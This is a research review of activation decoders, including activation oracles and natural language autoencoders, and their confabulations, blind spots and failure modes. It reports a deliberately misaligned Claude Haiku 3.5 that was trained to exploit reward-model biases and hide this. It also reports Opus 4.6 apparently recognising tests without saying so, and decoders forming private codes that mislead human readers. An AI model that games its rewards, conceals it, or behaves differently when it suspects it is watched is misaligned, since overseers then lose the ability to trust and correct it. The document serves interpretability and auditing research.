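Fornasiere, Menon and colleagues independently found the same effect in small OLMo 2 models with a preference for Italian food or a fixation on submarines. Oracles trained on an Italian-food model rarely detected that preference in related models, but they did detect the submarines. To explain this, Fornasiere and colleagues divide the activation for a prompt x into parts, roughly

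h(x) = μ + q(x) + δ(x)

where μ is common to all prompts, q(x) comes from the model's unusual behaviour, and δ(x) is the content of the prompt. The training answers are all about δ(x). If q(x) is present in every training example and no answer ever mentions it, the oracle learns to ignore it, just as it learns to ignore μ.

The two studies together make it unlikely that the oracle inherits the target's secrecy, which might have been a simpler explanation. When Fornasiere and colleagues repeated their test with Taboo models, each oracle did start from the weights of a model trained not to say the word. But Bersia and Gaintseva's training details describe every oracle as a LoRA on the original Qwen3-8B, which was not trained to keep a secret. The Italian-food models were not trained to avoid their subject either.

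It is less clear what happens inside the oracle. Bersia and Gaintseva removed the LoRA's changes from a few layers at a time, and the hidden word's probability recovered most when they removed them from layers 18 to 23. The activations entered at layer 18 in this experiment, so these are simply the first layers that could learn to ignore them. Linear probes could still tell the five words apart at layer 33, which suggests that the oracle retains the word without reporting it. But the probes may instead have recognised the individual fine-tuned models. Bersia and Gaintseva raise this possibility about their similar probes on the targets.

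Freezing the decoder might not prevent all such blind spots. In a scalar affine adapter, b can include −αμ, which cancels any component that is the same in every activation. The adapter can't remove a component that varies with the prompt, however, because it scales every direction by the same factor.

Both studies used models with strong, artificial quirks, so the effect may be weaker in practice. It matters most for behaviour that a model acquires during pretraining, because there may be no earlier version of the model without the behaviour to train an oracle on.

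### Answers and probabilities

Oracles usually answer whether or not the activations support an answer. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* tested the released Qwen3 oracles and found many answers too vague to check. When pressed for specifics, the oracles confidently made up details.

Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, tested whether any measure of confidence can identify an oracle's correct answers. They used the Taboo task with 20 words, four oracles and 6,000 samples for each combination of oracle and method. The oracle either wrote its answer freely or, in the forced-choice version, assigned a probability to each of the 20 words.

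They measured confidence in several ways, including asking the oracle for a number from 0 to 100 and counting how many of 20 sampled answers agreed. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 means the confidence is useless for telling them apart.

| Oracle | Accuracy, free answer | Accuracy, forced choice | AUROC, stated number | AUROC, agreement | AUROC, forced choice |
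|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41.4% | 64.6% | 0.516 | 0.829 | 0.940 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23.4% | 53.3% | 0.404 | 0.851 | 0.936 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 21.7% | 59.0% | 0.500 | 0.724 | 0.922 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43.3% | 55.0% | 0.531 | 0.887 | 0.959 |

The stated confidence score was useless for all four oracles. Gemma-2-9B output 100 almost every time, and Qwen3.6-27B's average score was higher for wrong answers than for right ones.

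Forced choice raised accuracy by 12 to 37 points with the same activations and oracle. Almost all the wrong free answers contained none of the 20 words. The oracle wrote something generic, such as "secret" or "password", or nothing. In a third to a half of these cases, forced choice identified the right word. The oracle had read this information from the activations, but the output prior kept it out of the free answers, so a free answer can understate what a fine-tuned decoder gets from an activation. Forced choice needs a list of possible answers, though, which an investigator looking for an unknown secret won't have.

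Bauer and colleagues found a similar problem with yes-or-no questions. When the original oracle had to detect sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), its accuracy was 50 percent because it tended to answer "No" to everything, but the difference between its scores for "Yes" and "No" had an AUROC of 0.83.

Agreement between samples is the most practical check when there is no list of candidates. In Bauer and colleagues' Taboo test, 46.6 percent of single answers were right. Keeping only the cases where at least eight of ten samples agreed raised accuracy to 94.3 percent but discarded four fifths of the cases. The check would also miss a wrong answer that an oracle gave consistently.

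### A decoder that no longer matches its target

Pepper and colleagues object that fine-tuning alters the model being interpreted and might change the representations under study. In the designs described here, the activations still come from the unmodified target model, because Karvonen and colleagues switch the LoRA off while collecting them and Li and colleagues fine-tune only the decoder.

Fine-tuning changes the decoder, which could reduce the benefit of matching it to the target. Li and colleagues' results suggest that the reduction is small, since their fine-tuned copies of Llama-3.1-8B described its features far better than the unmodified model did. Even a frozen decoder isn't in the target's normal state when it receives a layer-19 activation in place of a word.

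Pepper and colleagues also object that a retrained decoder has more room to make things up, which is harder to answer. Training can also teach a decoder to leave things out, as the blind spots show, so a user who gets no mention of a concept can't tell whether the target lacks it or the decoder has learned to ignore it. Comparing oracles trained on different models would help, since Bersia and Gaintseva's oracles often missed the word hidden by the model they were trained on but could still report other words.

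## Whether answers come from the activation, the input text or the decoder's own knowledge

A decoder can answer a question about an activation correctly without revealing anything about the target model, because it may recover the input text from the activation and answer from that, or use a fact from its own pretraining. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* tests both possibilities on Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-8B, the two models in its cross-family comparison.

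### Answering from the text alone

The study used factual questions from a benchmark used in earlier work on decoders. The target model reads a fragment such as "the reverse of the New Zealand fifty-cent coin", and the decoder has to name the official currency. The researchers compared untrained Patchscopes and a decoder fine-tuned on the LatentQA data with an ordinary copy of the same model, which received the fragment and the question as text and no activations.

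On Llama, the fine-tuned decoder and the text-only model both averaged 64 percent across six kinds of fact. On Ministral, the text-only model averaged 68 percent and the fine-tuned decoder 61 percent. Patchscopes averaged 38 percent on Llama and 27 percent on Ministral, even though it had one attempt per decoder layer and only one had to be right.

The target and the decoder were copies of one model and had the same facts, so a decoder that read the target's knowledge perfectly would score about as well as the model does when it answers from the text. The researchers expected a decoder with real access to that knowledge to beat the text-only model, but there is little reason why it should. The tie is no evidence against the decoder, but it means that a high score on this benchmark can't show that a decoder read anything beyond the input.

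The question can also influence the answer. When the researchers added a statement to the question that the New Zealand coin's currency must be the shekel, the fine-tuned decoder's output agreed with it.

### Turning activations back into text

A decoder can answer from the input text only if the activations contain enough of it. To measure how much, the researchers trained separate models, called inverters, on 8.8 million web passages to reconstruct text from layer-15 activations. An ordinary Llama then answered the benchmark questions from the reconstructed text.

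Given the activations of every token, a Llama inverter reproduced the text almost word for word, scoring 95 out of 100 on BLEU, which measures matching word sequences. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Basis for the answer | Currency | Food's country | Athlete's position | Athlete's sport | Product's company | Star's constellation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original text, ordinary Llama | 82 | 58 | 59 | 76 | 67 | 43 | 64 |
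| Recovered text, ordinary Llama | 82 | 59 | 58 | 76 | 68 | 42 | 64 |
| Recovered text, Llama fine-tuned on LatentQA as text | 79 | 52 | 52 | 39 | 55 | 46 | 54 |
| Activations from layers 1–15, fine-tuned decoder | 79 | 45 | 66 | 84 | 67 | 41 | 64 |
| Activations from layer 15 only, fine-tuned decoder | 78 | 30 | 68 | 83 | 66 | 42 | 61 |

The first two rows differ by at most one point, so this experiment mostly repeats the first experiment with a near-perfect copy of the text, but it does show that the decoder had access to the text.

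On questions about athletes, the decoder beats inversion by 10 points on positions and 7 on sports when both use layer 15 alone, with more than a thousand questions of each kind. The paper nevertheless states that inversion always outperforms the decoder in this setting. The decoder's lead is larger over the Llama fine-tuned on the same LatentQA questions with text in place of activations. The target's activations may already encode the sport by layer 15, which would make it easier to read from them than to infer from a name. Fine-tuning on text may instead have made that Llama worse at the task. On Ministral, the same comparison shows almost no gap for sports, though the gaps for positions and companies remain.

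A single activation contains much less of the text. The best inverter from one activation was T5-Base, a small Google model, with a BLEU score of 13. It changed "after moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" into a phrase about moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005.

| Basis for the answer | Currency | Food's country | Athlete's position | Athlete's sport | Product's company | Star's constellation |
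|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patchscopes, any of 32 decoder layers | 31 | 21 | 41 | 73 | 32 | 28 |
| Patchscopes, layer 15 into the first layer | 11 | 9 | 8 | 16 | 7 | 6 |
| Text recovered by T5, ordinary Llama | 44 | 25 | 21 | 49 | 39 | 5 |
| Text recovered by Llama, ordinary Llama | 23 | 22 | 26 | 47 | 30 | 5 |

Text recovered by the T5 inverter gave the right answer about 30 percent of the time on average, less than half the rate for the full text. It easily beat Patchscopes on five of the six kinds of fact when Patchscopes had only one attempt. But the inverter had trained on millions of passages and Patchscopes had no training, so the comparison doesn't show that Patchscopes works by inversion.

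The stadium example also shows that recovering text can be hard to separate from reading conclusions. The input never calls Pizza Hut Park a stadium. Either T5 inferred this, or the activation already represented the park as a stadium and the inverter passed that on. The researchers think the second explanation is unlikely, because they trained the inverter to reproduce the input exactly.

### Facts that only the target has learned

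To separate the target's knowledge from the decoder's, the researchers taught the target model facts that the decoder had never seen. Their dataset, PersonaQA, describes 72 fictional people, each with a country and a favourite food, drink, music genre, sport and board game. Language models wrote 250 biographies and 250 interviews for each person, and the researchers fine-tuned the target on these texts. The target then read only "My name is" and a person's name, and the decoder answered questions about that person.

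PersonaQA has three versions. In the original, each person's facts suit their name, so Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan and likes cricket. PersonaQA-Shuffled gives each person someone else's facts, so Aziz comes from France and likes skiing. Everything in PersonaQA-Fantasy is invented, including a country called Veloria and a sport called zephyrball.

The researchers liken the shuffling to Hewitt and Liang's control tasks. An important difference is that Hewitt and Liang trained the probe on the random answers, whereas here only the target model learns them. A decoder that has never seen the shuffled facts can name Aziz's new country only by reading it or by luck.

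The table shows the fine-tuned decoder's accuracy on Llama, in percent. In the third row, the target has learned the shuffled facts but the researchers score the answers against the original ones.

| Facts the target learned | Facts used for scoring | Country | Food | Drink | Music | Sport | Board game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 72 | 19 | 1 | 33 | 29 | 42 |
| Shuffled | Shuffled | 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 8 | 1 |
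| Shuffled | Original | 94 | 17 | 3 | 49 | 36 | 42 |
| Fantasy | Fantasy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The decoder almost always gave the country that suits the name, even though the target had learned a different one. On Ministral, accuracy for countries fell from 100 percent on the original facts to 1 percent on the shuffled ones. Patchscopes still scored 24 percent for sports and 27 percent for board games on the shuffled facts. An ordinary Llama given 32 guesses and no activations scored 19 percent on each, so most of Patchscopes' success probably comes from popular answers and repeated attempts.

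The researchers conclude that the decoder was using its own knowledge. The swapped labels don't quite prove this, because the target is also a Llama model and learned in pretraining that Mohammad Aziz sounds like a Pakistani name. That association may have remained in the target's activations after it was fine-tuned on biographies of a Frenchman called Aziz, and the decoder could have read it there.

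The target may also not have recalled the new facts, since continuing "My name is Mohammad Aziz" doesn't require recalling a favourite board game. The target that learned the fantasy facts could complete between 50 and 92 percent of them when prompted directly, but that doesn't show that they were present at layer 15 when it read only the name. The fantasy test is also hard because the decoder would have to spell a word such as "Veloria" that it has never seen.

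### Is the decoder too expressive?

A further experiment gives stronger evidence that decoders add facts of their own. The researchers made a larger fantasy dataset with 200 people and at most ten possible answers per question, and trained a decoder on 160 of them. When the target model had been trained on all 200 people, the fine-tuned decoder averaged 24 percent on the 40 people left out of its own training. When the target was a plain Llama trained on none of the facts, the decoder averaged 27 percent on those 40. A decoder that reported only facts the target contained would have scored zero with the plain Llama.

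The researchers take the 24 percent as a sign that a decoder can describe the target's knowledge only if it shares that knowledge. Given the 27 percent, a simpler explanation may be that the decoder needed nothing from the target and was mostly guessing from a short list of answers.

The researchers describe such a decoder as "too expressive". Their experiments varied which facts the decoder had learned, not the size of the adapter or the number of trainable weights, so the term is misleading if it suggests either of those. In an appendix, they used Patchscopes to pair targets and decoders with different knowledge. Accuracy was 2 to 3 percent when only the target had learned the shuffled facts, and 19 to 35 percent when both had. The results table omits the pairing of a target that had not learned the facts with a decoder that had, which would show whether the decoder's knowledge is enough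 by itself.

Another appendix result suggests the opposite. The target read a list of a person's shuffled attributes that ended with "Their name is", and a decoder that had learned only the original facts had to supply the name. It got part of the name right in up to 14 percent of cases when reading the last layers, but never when the target had also learned the original facts. The decoder was the same in both cases, so the difference came from the target's activations. The paper gives the modest explanation that moving a late activation into the same layer of a closely related model largely lets that model finish the word the target was about to write.

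### Why a smaller adapter doesn't help

A smaller adapter is less able to look up answers itself, but the decoder's pretrained weights already contain the association between Mohammad Aziz and Pakistan. The adapter only has to pass on enough of the name for the decoder to recognise it, and an adapter of the form αh + b may do that as well as an MLP.

Freezing the decoder doesn't remove the problem either. Patchscopes trains nothing, but when it was used with the target that had learned the shuffled facts, its answers matched the original music genres 39 percent of the time and the shuffled ones 10 percent.

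The most useful tests hold the text and the decoder constant and change the target model's internal state. If the answer changes, neither the text nor the decoder's own knowledge can explain it.

### The same words in a different context

Jakkli and colleagues ran a test of this kind on the Activation Oracles released for Qwen3 (*Current activation oracles are hard to use*, 2026). Most of these oracles' training examples ask for words near an activation, so they expected text inversion to explain many correct answers.

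They wrote 25 pairs of problems, each with one complete version and one missing a necessary fact, such as the dimensions of a swimming pool. They took 54 neutral fragments, such as "That means we only need to", from the target's written reasoning on the complete problems. They inserted the same fragments into the target's reasoning on the incomplete problems and gave the oracle only the activations for the fragment. The fragment's words were identical in both versions, but in the incomplete version the target had been working on a problem it couldn't solve.

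In 53 of the 54 cases, the oracle gave the same verdict on whether information was missing. It reported missing information 59 percent of the time when nothing was missing and 57 percent of the time when something was. It did so 78 percent of the time with fragments that the target had written while confused, which suggests that the oracle responded to the wording. It never identified the missing fact.

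Two other tasks also could not be solved by recovering text, and the oracle did poorly on both. When asked what number the target was about to give as the answer to an arithmetic problem, it named the same few numbers, such as 10 and 12, whether the answer was 138 or −8,369. It was barely better than chance at detecting whether the target had changed its answer to please the user, with an AUROC of about 0.55 to 0.60. A probe reached 0.77, but the researchers tested it on its own training examples, so it may have memorised them.

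Without a good probe, it is unclear whether the oracle missed the information or the activations lacked it. The target may not have represented the missing dimensions at the words "we only need to", and it may not have computed a long sum before starting to write. The oracles weren't useful for these tasks, but a better decoder might still succeed.

The decoder's own knowledge caused a separate problem in tests on Qwen3 models, which often refuse to discuss subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests, or answer falsely, although they have the facts. Jakkli and colleagues asked an oracle what a target model was hiding and found that it revealed censored facts more readily without activations than with them. The oracle was itself a fine-tuned copy of Qwen3, and the fine-tuning seems to have weakened its refusals. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, their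 conference abstract, recommends running the oracle without activations as a standard check.

### When recovering the text is useful

Text inversion is a poor explanation of why a model did something, but it can be an accurate reading of an activation. An activation at one token contains information the target model has carried forward from earlier tokens, and the text alone doesn't show which information the model kept.

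In another experiment that illustrates this, Jakkli and colleagues edited the target's reasoning so that it reconsidered its answer for a different reason, but kept the words at the point where it did so, such as "Wait", the same. The oracle received activations only for those words. In 8 of 15 cases it correctly changed its explanation, each time by repeating a keyword from just before those words. In one case it mentioned digits beyond the last one, after the target had written about the "units digit". The oracle received no activations for that phrase, so the target must have moved the information to the positions the oracle did receive. This result is useful for studying what information is available at a given position, but someone who wants to know why the model reconsidered could have found out by reading the preceding sentence.

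The oracle recovered more from these activations than a language model could guess from the text alone. When predicting the tokens before a passage of reasoning, it scored 0.45 on F1, a measure of overlap, while a model that saw only the passage scored 0.20.

### The same words in a different model

Tasks with concealed information, such as Karvonen and colleagues' Taboo test, avoid the objection about text inversion. Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) later ran an experiment with a better control, reported in *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*. They fine-tuned three versions of each of four models, one to hide the word "moon", one to hide "ship" and one to hide "snow". They used existing decoders, which had been trained on the original models by checking whether the activation could be rebuilt from the description.

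All three versions of each model received the same prompts, none of which contained any of the three hidden words. The decoder named a version's own hidden word at 12 to 25 percent of the prompt tokens, and another version's at no more than 2.8 percent. Since the text and the decoder were the same for all three versions, only the activations can account for the difference.

PersonaQA-Shuffled has the same design but gave nearly the opposite result. This is probably because the word "moon" is useful throughout a conversation for a model trained to hint at it, while a person's favourite drink is not immediately useful for a model reading that person's name. Jakkli and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning a model to hint at a secret word may act like adding a strong constant vector to its activations, which would make the secret unusually easy to read. They found that an oracle could detect an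 added "pirate" vector too weak to visibly change the target model's writing.

Karvonen and colleagues designed their test of 100 fictional people in response to the PersonaQA result, and also shuffled the facts. An answer often applied to only three to five of the people, so always giving one common answer would score roughly 5 percent or less, well below the oracles' 14 percent on open-weight models. The oracles had never trained on these facts, so they were probably reading some of them from the activations.

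The targets answered most open questions correctly but got only about 55 percent of yes-or-no questions right, where guessing scores 50 percent. The oracles for Llama and Qwen did better than the targets on the yes-or-no questions. This is further evidence that the oracles were reading something from the activations, and it suggests that a target's activations may contain an answer even when the target fails to give it.

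### Recovering the text first and answering later

Bauer and colleagues tried to discourage text inversion through their choice of training questions. *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, from September 2026, instead makes inversion an explicit step. In its method, AVPO, one model turns the activation into text without seeing any question. A separate frozen model, Qwen3-32B, then answers questions from that text alone. The first model therefore can't guess a suitable answer from a question's wording, and a user can inspect the text each answer depends on.

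The inverter combines UAV's attention adapter with a LoRA on the decoder. It first learns to reproduce texts of up to 64 tokens from the activation at the last token. It then writes eight reconstructions for each activation, and a reward scores them:

R = 0.35G + 0.35D + 0.30A

G measures whether the text supports a correct answer to a question about the general meaning, D does the same for a question about a detail, and A is the overlap of names and numbers with the original. A better reconstruction z⁺ and a worse one z⁻ form a pair, and training minimises

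loss = −log σ(β [log π(z⁺|h)/π₀(z⁺|h) − log π(z⁻|h)/π₀(z⁻|h)])

Here π is the probability that the inverter assigns to a text, π₀ is the probability from a copy of the inverter frozen before the current round, σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is 0.1. The loss falls as the better text gains probability relative to the worse one. This procedure is called direct preference optimisation.

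The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B as both target and decoder. The maximum score is 1. An output counts as repetitive if at least half of its four-word sequences are repeats.

| Method | General meaning | Detail | Overall | Repetitive outputs | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation Oracle | 0.380 | 0.465 | 0.423 | – | – |
| LatentQA | 0.422 | 0.527 | 0.475 | – | – |
| UAV | 0.454 | 0.531 | 0.492 | – | – |
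| AVPO before preference training | 0.415 | 0.500 | 0.458 | 0.6% | 27 |
| AVPO after one round | 0.480 | 0.541 | 0.511 | 16.3% | 43 |
| AVPO after four rounds | 0.593 | 0.624 | 0.608 | 28.4% | 49 |

Over four rounds, the overall score rose from 0.458 to 0.608, compared with 0.492 for the best earlier method. The share of repetitive outputs also rose, from under 1 percent to 28 percent, and reached 56 percent with the larger Mistral-Small-24B as both target and decoder.

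The gain is hard to interpret because Qwen3-32B supplied the rewards during training, answered the test questions and graded the answers. The inverter may have learned to write text suited to this particular model. In a smaller experiment with Qwen3-4B, one round of training raised the score for general meaning from 0.254 to 0.334 and the score for detail from 0.335 to 0.403. The reconstructions supported better answers but didn't recover more of the names and numbers. The overlap of names and numbers, which doesn't depend on a judge, went from 0.232 to 0.228.

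A test on 250 one-sentence summaries of patient notes shows what the training improved and what it made worse. GPT-4.1-mini graded the findings, and fixed rules checked the other columns. The last row gives the question-answering model's scores without any text.

| Method | Correct name | Invented name | Age within two years | Correct sex | Key finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAV | 8% | 87% | 32% | 100% | 4% |
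| Activation Oracle | 1% | 99% | 33% | 99% | 1% |
| LatentQA | 9% | 90% | 39% | 100% | 2% |
| AVPO before preference training | 0% | 6% | 49% | 96% | 11% |
| AVPO after four rounds | 3% | 10% | 27% | 70% | 12% |
| No text | 0% | 0% | 20% | 70% | 0% |

AVPO invented names far less often than the other decoders, but it had the same advantage before preference training, so most of that advantage comes from the two-stage design. When the recovered text contains no name, the second model can decline to give one. Preference training lowered accuracy on the patient's sex from 96 percent to 70 percent, the same as with no text. The inverter had been recovering the patient's sex but stopped including it in the text, probably because few training questions were about it.

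The second model can still add its own knowledge to the text it receives. AVPO also learns only to recover the input, so it isn't designed to reveal conclusions the target has reached but the text doesn't state. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* includes a similar two-step test on PersonaQA-Shuffled, in which an inverter recovered the prompt and another model answered from it. This approach scored between 0 and 5 percent on every attribute.

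## Decoders trained so that the activation can be rebuilt from the description

A decoder trained on given descriptions can lower its loss by learning what such descriptions usually look like. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) instead trained the decoder to write text from which a second model could rebuild the activation. The decoder is a complete language model with far more capacity than most adapters, but it is rewarded only if its text carries information about the activation. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, built these natural language autoencoders (NLAs) for several Claude models and released others for open models.

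### Two models and one reconstruction error

An NLA consists of a decoder and a reconstructor, which both start as copies of the target model. The decoder receives an activation h and writes a description z. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that h came from. It reads z, and a learned affine map turns its activation at the last token into an estimate ĥ(z). Training minimises

loss = E‖h − ĥ(z)‖²

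where every h has length 1.

The decoder's only adapter is a fixed number α, which multiplies h before the result replaces a word embedding. To choose α for the open models, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained decoders on correct descriptions and on randomised ones, then picked the α with the largest gap in final loss between the two. This gap is similar to selectivity, because a decoder trained on randomised descriptions can learn the output prior, but the activation doesn't help it predict the description. In informal tests, adding a learned affine map in front of the decoder improved performance slightly, and the researchers weakly recommend it. A better map seems to add little when the whole decoder can adapt to its input.

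Training began with supervised learning. Claude Opus 4.5 read text snippets and listed the features that a language model would probably use to predict what came next. The decoder learned to write these lists from the activation at each snippet's last token, and the reconstructor learned to rebuild the activation from the list. Without this warm start, the decoder wrote nonsense because it had never received a later-layer activation in place of a word. Some early runs that skipped the warm start degenerated into garbled text even as reconstruction improved.

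The decoder is then trained with reinforcement learning. It samples several descriptions of each activation, and a description gets a higher reward when its reconstruction error is lower. The update makes the higher-reward descriptions more probable. At the same time, the reconstructor is trained by regression to predict h from the new descriptions. No gradient passes between the two models. A penalty keeps the decoder's word probabilities close to their values after the warm start, which helps keep the text readable.

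The researchers measure reconstruction by the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − loss / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the average activation. The FVE was typically 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start and 0.6 to 0.8 after reinforcement learning. For Gemma 3 27B, it rose from 0.38 to 0.71 in a day and a half on 16 GPUs.

### Why ignoring the activation earns nothing

Suppose the decoder ignores h, so that z is unrelated to it. Then

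E‖h − ĥ(z)‖² = E‖h − h̄‖² + E‖h̄ − ĥ(z)‖²

The last term can't be negative, so the FVE can't exceed zero, no matter how fluent and well formatted the descriptions are. Cross-entropy on given descriptions lacks this safeguard, as Pepper and colleagues showed when they got large gains from a constant bias vector.

Zhang and Turner (2026), in *How robust are natural language autoencoders to initialization?*, tested what reinforcement learning does to text that carries no information. They trained NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B and added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every warm-start description. The decoder learned to end every description with it. Reinforcement learning removed the sentence completely in fewer than 100 of about 780 steps. In a second run, Claude worked a love of Carthage into the descriptions themselves. The share of descriptions mentioning the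 city fell to 9 percent within 100 steps and 0.6 percent within 200. The decoder had a limit of 150 tokens, so useless words left less room for information about the activation.

Tests on vectors that no text produced give more evidence that NLAs depend on the activation. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* adds and subtracts the activations of single words to form analogies, such as king − man + woman, and checks whether the decoder names the missing word. For four released NLAs, 80 to 87 percent of descriptions named it, and almost none mentioned the subtracted word. In cases where the last word's activation alone never led the decoder to the answer, the combined vector still did so 77 to 82 percent of the time, so the decoder wasn't just naming words associated with the last word.

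The reward doesn't discourage text inversion. The reconstructor starts as the target model's own early layers, so a verbatim copy of the input would let it recompute much of the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw descriptions that quoted the input. For many training activations, the input was longer than the description and couldn't be copied completely, but a short input could be copied in full.

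It is also unclear how much reinforcement learning improves reading in general. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues fine-tuned NLA decoders on the LatentQA data, which turned them into question-answering decoders like Activation Oracles. They all beat a decoder fine-tuned on LatentQA without NLA training first, but the version with only a warm start sometimes beat versions trained with reinforcement learning. Decoders that had first learned to reproduce the tokens before an activation, which takes less compute, were often about as good.

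### Auditing Claude models

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used NLAs to investigate Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. An early version sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The user's supposed native language appeared in the descriptions well before the model answered, sometimes before any plausible clue in the prompt. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data and found examples that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers.

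In a more controlled test, an AI agent audited a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that an earlier project had deliberately misaligned. The model's training data included invented documents about an Oxford study of 52 biases in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of them and hide this. The agent succeeded if it found that the model knew its odd habits exploited known biases. Agents with an NLA could succeed without access to the training data, but an SAE didn't reliably help. The NLA didn't significantly increase the number of individual biases the agents found.

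The researchers had started this NLA from the misaligned model, so the decoder's weights already contained knowledge of the invented study, and it could have mentioned the study whatever the activation held. An auditor benefits either way, but the result is weaker evidence about what the activations represent. NLAs for a later layer mentioned specific biases but not reward models, which suggests that the activation does influence the answer. Giving the same decoder activations from an ordinary Haiku 3.5 would be a useful control.

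NLA descriptions also suggested that Opus 4.6 recognised tests without saying so. The researchers sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript if any of the 50 descriptions referred to an evaluation. This happened in 4 percent of ordinary coding transcripts and in more than 5 percent of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never said it suspected a test. The share of counted transcripts fell or stayed level when the researchers made prompts more realistic, and changed as expected when they added vectors meant to increase or reduce test awareness.

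Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that a state representing artificial wording or benchmark formatting would respond in the same way. The experiments show that the descriptions track something that differs between tests and normal use, but not that it is a belief about being tested.

### How many claims are true

The Opus 4.6 NLA often got details wrong. According to figures that Zhang and Turner cite from Anthropic's study, 64 percent of its claims about a text's theme were accurate, compared with 28 percent of those about named entities and 24 percent of those about other details. Claims that recurred in descriptions of neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat with further training, even though deleting a true claim harmed reconstruction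 more, on average, than deleting a false one.

In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) retrained NLAs for three open models and gave each description to separate runs of a judge model. One run answered questions from the description alone, another compared its claims with the source text, and another counted faults in the writing. As training continued, the descriptions became more useful for answering questions but contained more unsupported claims and more writing faults. An index of these two problems had correlations of 0.78, 0.96 and 0.90 with FVE. The index and FVE each drift in one direction during a run, so the correlations alone don't show that better reconstruction causes confabulation.

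In the four NLAs that Anthropic released, between 76 and 93 percent of claims were unsupported or contradicted by the source. One text gave the musician Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description from the NLA for Qwen2.5-7B correctly included that the text was stating someone's real name, but it listed Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell as possible names. As with *Universal Activation Verbalizer*, the decoder replaced a missing detail with a wrong one of the same type.

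These percentages may overstate how often an NLA misdescribes the activation. The judge saw only the text before the activation, but the warm start teaches the decoder to predict what comes next. A correct prediction can be unsupported by the earlier text, and so can a conclusion that the target model has reached but not written down, which is what a user most wants to find. Neither case explains the invented names.

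### Good reconstruction from false descriptions

Zhang and Turner also asked Claude to make every warm-start statement false but related to the text. They compared the resulting NLA with one trained normally. Claude Opus 4.8 then judged their claims about 1,000 new texts, giving partial credit to claims that were partly true.

| Warm-start descriptions | FVE after warm start | Final FVE | Plausible claims after warm start | Plausible claims at the end |
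|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The second NLA reconstructed activations almost as well as the first, although 99.3 percent of its claims were implausible. Reinforcement learning made the normal NLA less truthful as well. A user who saw only the final FVE would have no reason to distrust either NLA.

However, the false descriptions weren't random, so this isn't a control task in Hewitt and Liang's sense. Claude nearly always quoted the text's final word correctly, and its false statements often stayed close to the subject. Zhang and Turner suggest that the few true words may be enough for good reconstruction. Another NLA, which they trained only on the final paragraph of each normal description, the one covering the last token, reached an FVE of 0.67. They also suggest that the false claims may vary with the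 text in a pattern that the reconstructor can learn.

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) measured which claims the reconstruction depends on. The study replaced 1,517 specific claims by the released Qwen2.5-7B NLA with false alternatives, one at a time, and reconstructed the activation after each change. A claim counts as grounded if the change lowers the reconstruction score by more than a threshold. The overall score was 0.84, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but only 1.6 to 4.2 percent of the claims were grounded, depending on the threshold.

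Dingeto calls the central estimate of about 2 percent a lower bound because the test misses many claims that matter. In a related check, the test recovered a topic known to be in the activation only 28 percent of the time. Probes were about a third as accurate at recovering specific facts as at recovering the general subject. The decoder may therefore be inventing details that the activation barely contains, and the reward does little to prevent this because those details hardly affect the reconstruction.

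### Private codes

False wording can also help reconstruction. A decoder could consistently write "mirror" whenever a story involves a lamp, and the reconstructor could learn that "mirror" means lamp. The reward would be high, but a human reader would think the story involves a mirror.

Dingeto looked for such codes in synthetic stories and marketplace scenes built from templates, so the true content was known exactly. The codes appeared in all five standard training runs. The share of grounded statements exceeded the share of true ones by 30 to 80 percentage points. One code used a detail that came after the activation's position in the text, so the activation couldn't have contained it.

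Dingeto tested whether the codes were private by replacing the reconstructor with one that had never seen the decoder's output. The share of code-carrying details that were grounded fell from 53–89 percent to 8–23 percent. True statements remained grounded, so the new reconstructor wasn't simply worse.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found little sign of hidden messages in their NLAs. Paraphrasing a description, reordering it or translating it into French lowered the FVE only slightly. But these changes preserve meaning, so "mirror" would still mean mirror and the code would still work. Their test rules out codes that depend on exact wording or order, but not codes made of false statements.

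Dingeto then trained an NLA on Pythia-160M, a small model trained on ordinary text, and checked the words that its descriptions said were in the input. In the control model, 48 percent of the stated words were grounded but only 6 percent were true. Some of the false words may have been near misses, such as "ship" for "boat", which move the reconstruction in roughly the right direction without any private code. A near miss should still help a new reconstructor, whereas a private code shouldn't. Dingeto's results from swapping reconstructors come from the synthetic texts, so they don't show which explanation applies to Pythia-160M.

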